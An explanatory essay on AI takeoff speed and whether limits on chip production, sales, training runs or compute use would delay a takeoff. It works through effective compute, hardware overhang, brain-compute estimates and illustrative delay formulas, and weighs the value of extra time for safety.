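# Does a slow AI takeoff make limits on computing hardware more or less useful for safety?

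## What takeoff speed and hardware restrictions are

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from automating much of AI research to far exceeding human experts. A takeoff that lasts a few months is fast, and one that lasts several years is slow. The length matters because AI systems that do AI research help build their own successors, and nobody knows how quickly that feedback loop would run. Some researchers want to delay or slow the loop by limiting the specialized chips that AI depends on. Whether such a limit would help depends partly on how fast takeoff would otherwise be, and people who agree about the danger disagree about whether a slow takeoff makes limits more or less useful.

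### When takeoff starts and how long it lasts

Forecasters mark the start and end of takeoff by what AI can do, but they choose different milestones, so the same future can count as slow under one definition and fast under another. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks several milestones in its computer model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). An early one is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. Next comes the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human AI researchers obsolete, and later an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last is superintelligence, which exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures takeoff from the Automated Coder to the AI that matches top experts.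 Gan sets the length of a full-speed takeoff at 1.5 years, a number the AI Futures Project had offered as a worked example. An older definition, from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, runs from the point where AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point where it could do all of them.

Takeoff speed is different from the timeline, which is the time from now until takeoff begins. Timelines have shortened sharply in recent months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that somewhat under 50 percent. Neither forecast covers how long takeoff would last. In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that getting from Automated Coder to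 superintelligence would take less than a year and a 60 percent chance that it would take less than three, which leaves considerable room for a slow takeoff.

A takeoff can come late and still be fast. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects today's large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text) to stall before reaching superintelligence, and a different, more brain-like method to overtake them, "probably" in five to 25 years. He guesses that getting from the first impressive version of that method to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and that one gaming graphics chip might be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. If so, tens of thousands of actors could train one. On this view, knowing the location of every giant data center would help a government only marginally.

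A takeoff could start early but be slow. For example, AI could take over a leading company's coding in 2027, and progress could then drag because each further step needs more chips than the company has. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, the acceleration fades and superintelligence doesn't arrive until more computing power is available. Governments might also slow a takeoff on purpose. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China hold back superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

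Some people prefer an early, slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 essay, makes the case for it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do almost everything people can.) The essay quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that many at the company thought this the safest of the four combinations of early or late with slow or fast. One reason given is that safety researchers can experiment on very powerful systems during takeoff, which makes a month then worth more than a month before it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also describes a slower takeoff as easier to make safe, and suggests that the most advanced developers may at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models.

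When an AI takeoff starts may well be linked to how fast it goes. In the AI Futures Project's model, an early takeoff tends to be a fast one, because some of the same assumptions drive both. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, is not sure that earlier means faster. He suspects that a late takeoff could be extremely fast because so many chips would have accumulated by then.

### Chips, spending and algorithms

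Compute can mean an amount of computing work, measured in single arithmetic operations (FLOP), or the capacity to do that work, measured in FLOP per second. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI, which skilled people are needed to combine. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that a government can count or withhold, and a handful of firms dominate several steps in making them. Proposals to restrain AI often start with chips for these reasons.

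How much compute a developer has depends on how much it spends and how many operations each dollar buys. Both have risen greatly. According to Heim, Anderljung and colleagues in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over the thirteen years to 2024, doubling roughly every six months.

Algorithmic progress adds to this. A better method reaches the same capability with less compute, so it does the work of extra chips. Researchers combine the two in a quantity they call effective compute:

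effective compute = physical compute × gain from algorithmic progress

Suppose a company doubles the compute in its largest training run and also finds a method that reaches any given level of performance with a third of the operations. Its effective compute has gone up sixfold. Without the extra hardware, it would still have gone up threefold. A hardware freeze, under which installed compute stops growing but stays in use, would therefore stop the growth that comes from adding chips but not the growth that comes from better methods. If AI systems could improve AI software fast enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips, there would be a software intelligence explosion. Much of the disagreement about hardware limits is about whether that can happen.

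The formula is less simple than it looks. Saying that a new method reaches "the same capability" with less compute requires choosing a measure of capability, and AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". A better method also does little for an existing model until the developer trains again with it. When the group added that retraining time to its forecasting model in August 2026, the forecast probability of very fast takeoffs fell. Developing better algorithms also requires chips, because researchers find them largely by running experiments.

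### Training, experiments and running

An AI company uses its chips to train models, to run experiments that look for better methods, and to run finished models, which is called inference. Some finished models serve paying customers, and others work inside the company, increasingly on research. The company chooses how to divide its compute among these uses. In Gan's scenario, a company moving at full speed gives half its compute to research that makes AI more capable, 5 percent to safety research, and the rest to customers.

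Training needs far more chips at once than running a model does. It adjusts the model's internal numbers in a long series of steps, each building on the one before, so a company that wants to finish within months has to split every step across many chips with very fast connections between them. The essay Keep the Future Human uses 10^27 operations as an example of a ceiling for a training run. A single chip that sustained 10^15 operations per second would need more than 30,000 years to complete a run of that size. Finishing in 100 days would take about 116,000 such chips working together.

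Running the finished model differs from training it because each question is a small, separate task. A copy of the model may need only a few chips, and different copies can run in different buildings. If each copy used eight chips, the cluster in the example could run about 14,500 copies as soon as training ended. So the chips that train the first AI able to do research can then run many copies of it as researchers. Even if each copy needs only a few chips, a company with hundreds of millions of customers may use more chips in total to run models than it ever used to train one.

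Heim and colleagues point out that an inspector can learn something about what a cluster's chips are doing from its internet traffic, without seeing the data itself. A cluster that serves customers needs constant traffic, while a training cluster typically reads data stored on site.

### Four kinds of restriction

"Limiting hardware" can mean several policies that have little in common beyond the chips.

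The first is a limit on making chips. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls AI's reliance on one very specific supply chain a significant source of leverage, and a limit on production uses that leverage most directly. Governments could limit production without banning it. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a fallback for ordinary consumer chips: if production were on course to reach about twice its present level, governments could cap it and let manufacturers trade permits, or require a redesign that makes the chips useless for training AI.

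Governments can also limit who may buy chips. The leading example is US export controls on sales of high-end chips to China. These controls change who holds the chips but may have little effect on the total number in the world, since American companies may buy the chips that Chinese companies cannot.

Some restrictions limit the size of training runs rather than the ownership of hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict training above set FLOP thresholds and track chips to check compliance. Existing law is much milder. The European Union's AI Act has a compute threshold, as did a California bill that the governor vetoed, but Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats such thresholds as a way to select models for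 closer scrutiny, not to forbid them. Any fixed threshold also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve, and it misses small specialized systems. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed.

The last kind of restriction limits how companies may use chips they have already installed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, describes several versions. The strictest makes companies devote all their compute to outside customers, which amounts to a pause in developing stronger models. A less strict version reserves at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving 5 percent for making AI more capable. Another lets companies use models for AI research only if those models are at least nine months old.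 In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo suggested a simpler rule of 80 percent for customers and 20 percent for research and development. The think tank IFP prefers incentives, which would apply only once automated research crosses a danger threshold that regulators have set in advance.

### Limiting the flow and limiting the stock

Limits on making and selling chips affect only new chips, so owners of installed chips can keep using them around the clock. Limits on training runs and permitted uses also apply to chips already installed.

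Stopping chip deliveries reduces the compute available for capability research much more slowly than restricting how a company uses its chips. In Gan's scenario, a company's compute doubles every six months. If deliveries stopped on the first day of takeoff, the company would have about 11 percent less compute after one month than it otherwise would, and one eighth of what it otherwise would after 18 months. Under the rule that leaves 5 percent of compute for capability research, a company that had been using half its compute for that research would have to cut that share tenfold on the first day, even though it kept all its chips.

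Limits on chips that already exist require inspections inside data centers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, which explains the agreement in *AI 2040*, describes inspectors at both chip factories and data centers. Inspectors at the factories would make sure that new chips go to registered sites. Inspectors at those sites would let the United States see what at least 98.5 percent of China's chips are doing, and China would have a similar view of American chips.

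Overhang is the amount by which developers could quickly scale up AI once they are able or allowed to, because unused compute is available. People use the word in several conflicting ways, and some mean only that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. *Taboo “compute overhang”* recommends either avoiding the term or tying it to how far the largest training runs could quickly grow, which is close to the sense here. A cap on training runs can create an overhang directly, because chips that were doing other work under the cap can be used for larger runs when it lifts.

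### The two rival answers

One answer is that a slow takeoff makes limits on new hardware more useful. A fast takeoff might need only the chips already installed, in which case a ban on new ones would come too late. A slow takeoff would probably need many more chips than exist when it begins, so cutting off the supply could add years when safety researchers have powerful systems to study and governments can see what those systems can do.

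The opposite answer is that a slow takeoff makes such limits less useful, and perhaps harmful. A slow takeoff already gives people time to respond, so extra time helps less. The limit would also have to hold for years while smugglers evaded it, algorithms improved and the forgone benefits of AI added up. If it failed, developers might scale up all at once, turning the slow takeoff into a fast one.

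## The argument that a fast takeoff could run on chips already installed

A ban on new chips can only slow a takeoff that needs new chips. An early argument about when it would need them comes from the researchers Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, asked what happens if hardware becomes good enough for human-level AI long before anyone knows how to write the software. ("Singularity" was then a common word for a runaway AI takeoff.)

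### Whether chips or ideas come last

The paper starts from a forecast that was popular at the time. Computing power had been getting exponentially cheaper for decades. If this trend, known as Moore's law, continued, more processing power than a human brain has would become cheap within a few decades, the software would follow within another two decades, and human-level AI would arrive before 2060.

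Critics usually attack the step from hardware to software, since having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to program a mind. Sandberg takes this objection seriously in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post that summarizes the argument. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved comparably. Progress may have depended on rare ideas, and on experiments that take time however many people run them. Sandberg thought that 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten.

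How sharp the takeoff is then depends on which ingredient arrives last. If it is hardware, researchers already know how to build a human-level AI but can't yet afford the chips, so they build it as soon as the largest machine within their budget can run it. Sandberg's examples of such machines were the successors of the Sequoia supercomputer and of Google's servers. The first AI takes up nearly all the compute its makers can afford, so they need more hardware to run more copies, or faster and larger ones. The takeoff therefore starts out no faster than hardware progress.

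Suppose chips become powerful enough for human-level AI, then keep improving for years before anyone knows how to build it. When somebody finds the missing idea, developers can run many copies of it right away. This surplus of computing power is called an overhang, and it makes a sudden takeoff possible.

The first kind of takeoff comes early and the second comes late. Sandberg concluded that it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth takeoff. He also thought the late, sharp kind was more dangerous, because most societies would be unprepared and whoever got there first would have a strong incentive to skimp on safety.

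### What a limit on new chips would do in each case

A limit on new chips works well if hardware is the last thing needed for takeoff. Cutting deliveries then slows the takeoff directly, and under a hardware freeze, further progress can come only from better algorithms. But if the last thing needed is a new idea, developers already have enough chips when the breakthrough comes, so a ban that starts afterward does almost nothing in the months that matter most.

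A ban is more useful if it starts years before the breakthrough. Suppose the world's compute doubles every two years and is just enough to run one human-level AI in 2030, but the idea needed to build one isn't found until 2050. By then there would be enough compute for 1,024 copies. A freeze that began in 2040 would limit that to 32. The freeze wouldn't necessarily delay the idea, but it would make the jump afterwards much smaller.

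Sandberg listed "perhaps even deliberate slowing of Moore's law" among possible preparations for a late breakthrough. He doubted that anyone would do it, because a late breakthrough would surprise most people almost by definition, and few would sacrifice much to prepare for something that seemed unlikely. He suggested two ways of bringing AI forward instead. Researchers could look for the missing ideas sooner, before so many chips had piled up, or they could speed up brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into software in enough detail that the copy works. Emulation would probably be short of hardware when it first worked, unless neuroscience had been the bottleneck.

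Developers today strain their budgets to train a model, but running a copy of it afterwards takes far less compute. At eight chips per copy, the 116,000-chip cluster described earlier could run about 14,500 copies of the model it had just trained. Today's AI is therefore a poor fit for the 2010 argument's assumption that an AI which strains its makers' budget leaves little compute for extra copies. An early takeoff can begin with an overhang too, even when developers have been buying every chip they can get.

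For a fast takeoff, the copies would also have to keep improving AI without more chips, for example by finding better training methods and data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this possibility.

### Limits on chip factories and AI that needs less hardware

Slower progress in chips would delay some kinds of AI more than others. *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, makes this point by comparing brain emulation with AI that people design from scratch. Estimates of the compute needed for emulation ranged from 10^18 to 10^43 operations per second, depending on how much biological detail the copy has to include. AI designed from scratch might need as much, or far less if good algorithms exist that evolution never found. Slower hardware progress would therefore make designed AI more likely to arrive before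 emulation.

Gwern's essay is mostly about whether governments could slow the progress of chips by regulating the factories that make them. Gwern didn't try to show that a slowdown was desirable, and warned that more expensive processors would hurt poor countries. Fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips. One new Taiwanese factory was expected to cost more than $9 billion, and one plant drew 55 to 65 megawatts of power, so a secret factory would be hard to build and even harder to hide. Gwern also argued that regulation would still work if it drove production into many small factories, since these would make chips more expensive and progress slower anyway. The political obstacles looked more serious, because China wanted its own advanced factories and, in Gwern's view, was very unlikely to accept limits on them.

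The programmer Anthony Berglas proposed making it illegal to produce faster computers. According to Gwern, Berglas reasoned that a small team of programmers anywhere might complete an AI, whereas nobody can make advanced chips in a garage. But a ban on faster computers would stop that team only if the computers it already owns are too slow. Berglas later decided that restricting hardware wouldn't work.

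Gwern's argument implies that a limit on new chips would mostly hold back AI that needs a lot of hardware. This is a problem for anyone who fears a fast takeoff, because AI that needs less hardware is best able to take off on chips that people already own. When Gwern was writing, the route that needed a lot of hardware was emulation. Now it is large language models, the leading route to advanced AI, so a chip limit would affect mainstream AI development much more than it would have in 2012. How much AI development it would leave unaffected depends on whether there is a method that needs far less hardware.

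### Whether one gaming card could run a human-level AI

Steven Byrnes expects a more brain-like method to overtake language models, and he thinks it would need very little computing power to run. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) gives a 75 percent chance that a single high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed. He counts an AI as human-level only if it can do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann.

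The estimate starts from the brain, which shows that some physical system can do the job with the brain's resources. A human brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and Byrnes assumes that each carries between 0.1 and one signal per second. He counts one arithmetic operation for each signal. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on the brain's computing power supplied the method, had allowed between one and 100. At the top of Byrnes's range, this gives:

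10^14 synapses × 1 signal per second × 1 operation per signal = 10^14 operations per second

The Nvidia RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's example, can do 8.3 × 10^13.

Byrnes considers 10^14 a generous upper bound, because engineers would not have to imitate neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly with far less work than it would need to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. For this reason he would cut the estimate by perhaps another factor of 100, though he admits he doesn't justify that number.

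The card also has to store the AI's learned information and read it quickly. Byrnes first put the brain's learned information at no more than about 10 gigabytes, which an RTX 4090 could read through 100 times a second. A reader then reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books nearly word for word, and in 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes. He kept his odds the same, saying he had already left room for errors of this size. But the card's own memory holds only 24 gigabytes, so the claim about a single card looks doubtful at the upper end of the new range.

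Commenters on the post thought the estimate was too low by much more than that. One objected that a graphics card reaches its advertised speed only on dense grids of numbers, while the brain's connections are sparse, so a card imitating the brain would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. It would have to perform about 10^17 operations per second, a thousand times Byrnes's figure, and moving the data in and out of memory would alone take about 100 cards. An engineer who works on AI chips assumed one byte for each of 68 trillion connections and arrived at 960 data-center chips, costing perhaps $50 million with the surrounding equipment. Another critic thought that learning, as opposed to using what has been learned, takes about 1,000 operations per synapse per second.

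Byrnes replied that these calculations assume engineers must copy the brain's wiring, when they only need to copy what it does. Existing programs handle speech, images and language with a tiny fraction of 68 terabytes of memory. His reply is fair on memory, but nobody can check how much of the wiring matters because nobody has built the brain-like AI in question.

A large AI company could run many copies of such an AI even at the critics' figures. The cluster of 116,000 chips from the earlier example could run about 1.2 million copies at 10^14 operations per second each, or about 1,200 at 10^17. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected 3 × 10^17, which would allow nearly 400. Any of these would amount to a substantial research staff working around the clock. The thousandfold disagreement matters more for who else could run one. Anyone with a gaming PC could do so at Byrnes's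 figure, while the critics' figures would require a company or a rich hobbyist with a lot of electricity. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that when such an AI arrives, the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies.

### Running an AI, training it and finding the method

Creating a human-level AI may take more chips than running one. Byrnes's estimate is for a mature method, about three years after it becomes widely known how to build an AI as good at science as von Neumann. The first version might need far more compute. Byrnes thinks that if he is wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, the most likely reason is that researchers will have missed some principle the brain uses and made up for it with brute force. In that case, a limit on new chips could matter a great deal.

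The amount of computation needed for training is a larger uncertainty. Raising a child to become a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of that engineer's work. For AI, the researcher Holden Karnofsky has suggested that training takes several hundred million times as much computation as a year of running the system, a ratio Byrnes thinks comes from extrapolating language models. If running the AI takes 10^14 operations per second, a ratio of 20 means training takes about 6 × 10^22 operations. One gaming card could do that in 20 years, or 240 cards in a month if the work divided perfectly among them, so almost no chip limit would prevent it. A ratio of 300 million means about 10^30 operations, a thousand times the 10^27 ceiling that one proposal would set for a training run. Developers would then need either far more chips or much better algorithms.

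Byrnes doubts that the ratio matters much for governance, because somebody would eventually leak the trained model and many people could afford to modify it. That argument applies only once a trained model exists, so the ratio still matters a great deal if a hardware limit is meant to delay the first one.

A fast takeoff could run on installed chips only if someone found an efficient enough algorithm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about fast takeoff for many years, wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually fit a human-level AI onto a home computer from 1995, but he guessed that getting fairly close might take a hundred or a thousand years. If he is right, the world has had enough hardware for three decades, and it has made no difference because nobody knows the program. Whether installed chips are enough depends on the algorithms people have at the time, so a limit on new chips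 can give people more time even when a perfect algorithm would run on old ones.

How long a limit on new chips would delay the dangerous discovery depends on whether the search for it needs many chips. Byrnes thinks the discovery will come from researchers who experiment with very small models and publish the results, and the limit would hardly affect them. *Foom & Doom 1* acknowledges that this is a minority view. By Byrnes's count, more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. Byrnes expects that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. If the majority is right, takeoff will probably begin on the giant clusters that a chip limit can affect.

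Some people who expect language models to lead to superhuman AI also think a ban on new chips would come too late to prevent it. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a plan to ban the construction of new AI data centers. In an online discussion of the plan, one participant guessed that enough chips already existed to produce "overwhelmingly superhuman AI" with some odd remaining weaknesses. The participant also guessed that ending all production of processors and graphics chips worldwide would make timelines only 1.3 to 3 times as long. If takeoff were otherwise two years away, that would delay it by about seven months to four years.

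The guess wasn't based on a calculation, and its range runs from nearly useless to very valuable. Another participant gave a good reason to lean towards the upper end. Engineers who already knew how to build superintelligence and had ten years to study the method could probably make it work in a single data center, but discovering the method with only one data center would be much harder. The guess also covers only the wait before takeoff, not how long takeoff would last. Stopping chip production could triple that wait and still be followed by a fast takeoff, since researchers would have spent the extra years learning to do more with the chips they had.

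### Where to set a limit on installed hardware

If installed chips might be enough for a takeoff, governments could try to restrict those too, but they would have to decide how much computing power is safe. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, an essay by a programmer, offers only very wide bounds. According to the essay, a Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer that performs about 25,000 operations per second, is almost certainly safe. Any of the ten largest supercomputers of 2023, which perform at least 6 × 10^16 operations per second, could almost certainly run a dangerous AI. The upper bound is 2.4 trillion times the lower one.

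There is little evidence about the range in between. The essay rates the Cray-1, a supercomputer from 1975, as probably safe, partly because people have had that much computing power for half a century without producing a human-level AI. We can infer from this that nobody had a suitable algorithm, but very little about what a Cray-1 could do with one. The essay notes that people can connect many permitted computers into a forbidden one, and suggests setting the legal limit at least 1,000 times below the dangerous level. Existing machines above the limit would also have to be phased out, probably over years, and many might end up on a black market.

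The same author's *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* argues that a stricter limit could sometimes be worse than a looser one. If an AI that reliably avoids harming others needs more hardware than one that doesn't, because it has more to work out, a limit could fall between the two requirements and permit only the harmful kind. The essay mentions limits proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to prevent superintelligence. These limits cover chips made with manufacturing processes of 28 nanometers or finer, and hardware capable of about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, or roughly 190 RTX 4090s.

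Commenters replied that an AI built by people who didn't know how to make it ethical would almost certainly be harmful, whatever hardware it had. One added that safety research could steadily reduce the extra hardware an ethical AI needs, in which case a limit that gave researchers more time would help. The author answered that the two minimums are fixed physical quantities, although nobody knows what they are.

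Even if the gap is real, a stricter limit makes it less likely that anyone builds a human-level AI at all, as the author concedes in a footnote. If a strict limit left a 20 percent chance that somebody builds one, and that AI were certain to be disastrous, the risk of disaster would be 20 percent. If a looser limit raised the chance of building one to 80 percent, but one in ten of the resulting AIs were benign, the risk would be 72 percent. The strict limit would be the worse choice only if it reduced the chance of anyone building such an AI by less than a tenth. That could happen if Byrnes is right and a gaming card is enough.

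## The argument that a slow takeoff gives a limit time to work, and the replies

If takeoff lasts for years and depends on chips not yet made, governments can lengthen it by cutting off the supply. The added time depends on how much progress would have come from new chips and how early in the takeoff the supply stops.

### How much delay a hardware freeze would bring

The calculation below is only an illustration and doesn't come from a published model. It borrows one idea from Open Philanthropy's framework, which treats takeoff as a distance in effective compute that developers have to cross.

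Suppose new chips add h orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute a year, and better algorithms add s. Without any restriction, takeoff lasts T years, so the whole distance is (h + s) × T. A hardware freeze takes L years from the start of takeoff to have any effect. At that point developers still have (h + s) × (T − L) to cross, and only algorithms to do it with. That takes them (h + s) × (T − L) / s years instead of T − L. The difference between the two is the delay:

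delay = (T − L) × h / s

If L is longer than T, takeoff is over before the freeze has any effect, and the delay is zero.

If chips multiply effective compute by four each year and algorithms multiply it by three, h is about 0.60 orders of magnitude a year and s is about 0.48. A five-year takeoff then covers 5.4 orders of magnitude. If the freeze takes a year to work, developers relying on algorithms alone need about nine years to cover what would have taken four. The takeoff therefore lasts about ten years instead of five.

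In a three-month takeoff, AI researchers might improve algorithms a thousandfold per year (s = 3) while chips grow no faster than before. A freeze on chip growth would lengthen the takeoff by about 18 days if it worked instantly, but not at all if it took a year to work, because the takeoff would already be over.

A freeze adds so little time to the fast takeoff partly because the takeoff is short, and partly because new chips would have supplied only a sixth of the progress. The small contribution from chips would limit the delay even in a longer takeoff. If algorithms improved a thousandfold a year but developers still had 5.4 orders of magnitude to cross, takeoff would last 18 months, and a freeze that took a year to take effect would add about five weeks.

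The growth rates in the example are close to recent ones. *Slowdown After 2028* compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which had about 24,000 chips, to one planned for 2026 with 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips. This is growth of about 3.55 times a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* uses a factor of five for the compute in training runs. With these figures the five-year takeoff gains 4.6 or 5.9 years, so it makes little difference which is right.

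The rate of algorithmic progress matters more, and it is less certain. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from five to 14 months, which would put the delay between 3.3 and 9.3 years. The formula also assumes a constant rate of progress, but in a real takeoff progress would probably speed up as AI took over more of the research.

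A takeoff could also be slow because the supply of chips is already growing slowly, and a freeze would then prevent less growth. A freeze adds the most time to a takeoff that is slow even though the supply of chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI expects growth in compute to slow without any new law, because larger clusters take longer to build. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI) describes a future in which the buildout slows sharply from about 2032 and AIs that learn slowly may invent nothing fundamentally new until the 2040s. If the supply of chips grew by only 1.5 times a year, a freeze that took one year to work would add 3.3 years to a ten-year takeoff, less than the five-year takeoff gained in the first example.

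### If the freeze also slows algorithms

Researchers need chips for experiments, so a freeze would probably slow algorithmic progress as well. Epoch AI expects a shortage of compute to make better algorithms harder to find. The blogger felipecalerof points out in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that some methods also work only in large models. Training a model the size of GPT-2 to reason step by step wouldn't have achieved much, however many experiments researchers ran.

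If algorithms add only s′ orders of magnitude a year once the freeze takes effect, the formula becomes:

delay = (T − L) × ((h + s) / s′ − 1)

The last column of the table assumes that the freeze cuts algorithmic progress in half.

| Length of takeoff without a freeze | Yearly gain from algorithms | Time before the freeze works | Delay | Delay if algorithmic progress also halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
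| 5 years | 3 times | 1 year | 5 years | 14 years |
| 5 years | 3 times | 3 years | 2.5 years | 7 years |
| 3 months | 1,000 times | None | 18 days | 4 months |
| 3 months | 1,000 times | 1 year | None | None |

Four months would be a meaningful gain in a fast takeoff, but the estimate assumes that a hardware freeze would halve the rate of discovery from the first day, which is too generous. Under a freeze, researchers keep all the chips they had. Their supply would have grown by about 40 percent in three months, so at the end of that time they have only 30 percent less compute than they would have had. It's hard to see how that could halve the rate of discovery, let alone from the first day. Over several years the shortfall becomes enormous, and a halving is easier to believe.

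Governments could also restrict research directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes limiting dangerous AI research and the size of training runs, while keeping today's AI applications available. If the research restrictions nearly stopped algorithmic progress, they would delay takeoff for as long as the agreement lasted. Enforcing them would be much harder than counting chips, because a government can hide a research group far more easily than a large data center.

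### What a month of delay is worth

The usefulness of a freeze is the length of the delay multiplied by how much good each day of delay does. The five-year delay in the slow takeoff is about a hundred times as long as the 18-day delay in the fast one. For the freeze to be equally useful in both, each day of delay would have to do about a hundred times as much good in the fast takeoff.

Delay also postpones the benefits of safe superintelligence, and Carlsmith roughly estimates how much it must reduce risk to be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 percent. If safe superintelligence would end both, a year's delay is worthwhile to someone who cares mainly about humanity's long future if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 percentage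 points. For someone who cares mainly about people alive now, the reduction must be about one percentage point. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily reduce risk by this much per year for a few years, though maybe not for decades.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers delay more harmful. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who already exist, and concludes that they should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe, since they will otherwise die of something else. Carlsmith says that Bostrom assumes a yearly death rate of 2.5 percent, and considers this too high. In many of Bostrom's cases, the best course is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. If the risk is low to begin with, he recommends no delay unless safety research is making exceptionally rapid progress. Even then, he would wait only a couple of months, Clark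 (2026) reports in *Import AI 445*.

A hardware freeze is a clumsy way to get a short pause at the end of takeoff. With the example's growth rates, it makes every remaining stage last 2.3 times as long, whether or not the extra time is useful. But it does lengthen the last stage, and the blogger felipecalerof argues that time is most valuable in "critical windows", when AI is nearly dangerous and researchers can experiment on systems that closely resemble the ones they fear. A freeze that lasts through a six-month window would stretch it to nearly 14 months, while one that ends earlier would only postpone it.

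People can also waste the time. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the team behind Plan A, the agreement in *AI 2040*, argues that a good five-year slowdown could reduce the risk more than a bad ten-year one. In a good slowdown, AI systems do much of the safety research, and they study the kind of AI that will become dangerous. Developers can also use methods that are safer but need more compute. In the essay's contrasting example, a long slowdown happens before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and researchers later have to throw away most of what they learned.

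The essay gives a 95 percent chance of a great future if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years, and a 20 percent chance if there is no slowdown. It gives a 50 percent chance for a crude ten-year slowdown, with harsh limits on compute and no exception for safety research. This scenario is the closest of the three to a simple hardware freeze. Its 30-point advantage over no slowdown averages three points a year, which would comfortably justify the delay on Carlsmith's figures. However, the essay's estimates are the guesses of one person, who helped write Plan A.

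A month is probably worth less in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, and none of these estimates shows otherwise. If AIs as good as human experts exist for several years before superintelligence does, companies and governments will notice and adapt even without a freeze, and researchers can use those AIs to work on safety. Researchers will presumably tackle the most promising problems first, so a sixth year of research should reduce the risk by less than the second did.

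Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts safety plans by how much time they need. The most ambitious takes ten years of international cooperation. A second takes one to three years, which the US government would have to secure, and a third relies on a leading company's head start of two to nine months. An extra 18 days would barely affect any of them. An extra five years could bring the second plan close to the first, but a world with a five-year takeoff may already have the time the second plan needs.

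The original risk also limits how much a delay can help. If a slow takeoff has a 4 percent chance of ending in disaster, no delay can reduce the risk by more than four percentage points, but at the upper end of Carlsmith's range, a five-year delay would have to reduce it by five points to be worthwhile. Someone who thinks a slow takeoff is fairly safe could therefore reasonably oppose a freeze even though it would add years. If the risk is 30 percent, diminishing returns would have to be extreme to cancel a hundredfold difference in the length of the delay.

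The time can be used for more than safety research. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Plan A proposes spreading AI development over about a decade instead of a single year, partly so that governments can deal with mass job losses and the concentration of AI power in a few companies and countries. These problems would remain in a slow takeoff, and some need years of legislation.

### How long the freeze has to hold

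In the first example, governments have to keep the freeze going for nine years to lengthen takeoff by five. Each year of the freeze adds less than seven months, because developers would have needed more than five months to make that year's progress with new chips.

If governments could sustain a freeze for only four years, it would add at most 2.2 years to takeoff. Any takeoff longer than about 2.8 years would be delayed by that full amount, assuming chip growth returned to its old rate after the freeze rather than surging. A slower takeoff therefore makes a freeze more useful only until takeoff is long enough to outlast the freeze. Beyond that point the delay stays the same, so the freeze becomes less useful if each month of delay is worth less in a slower takeoff.

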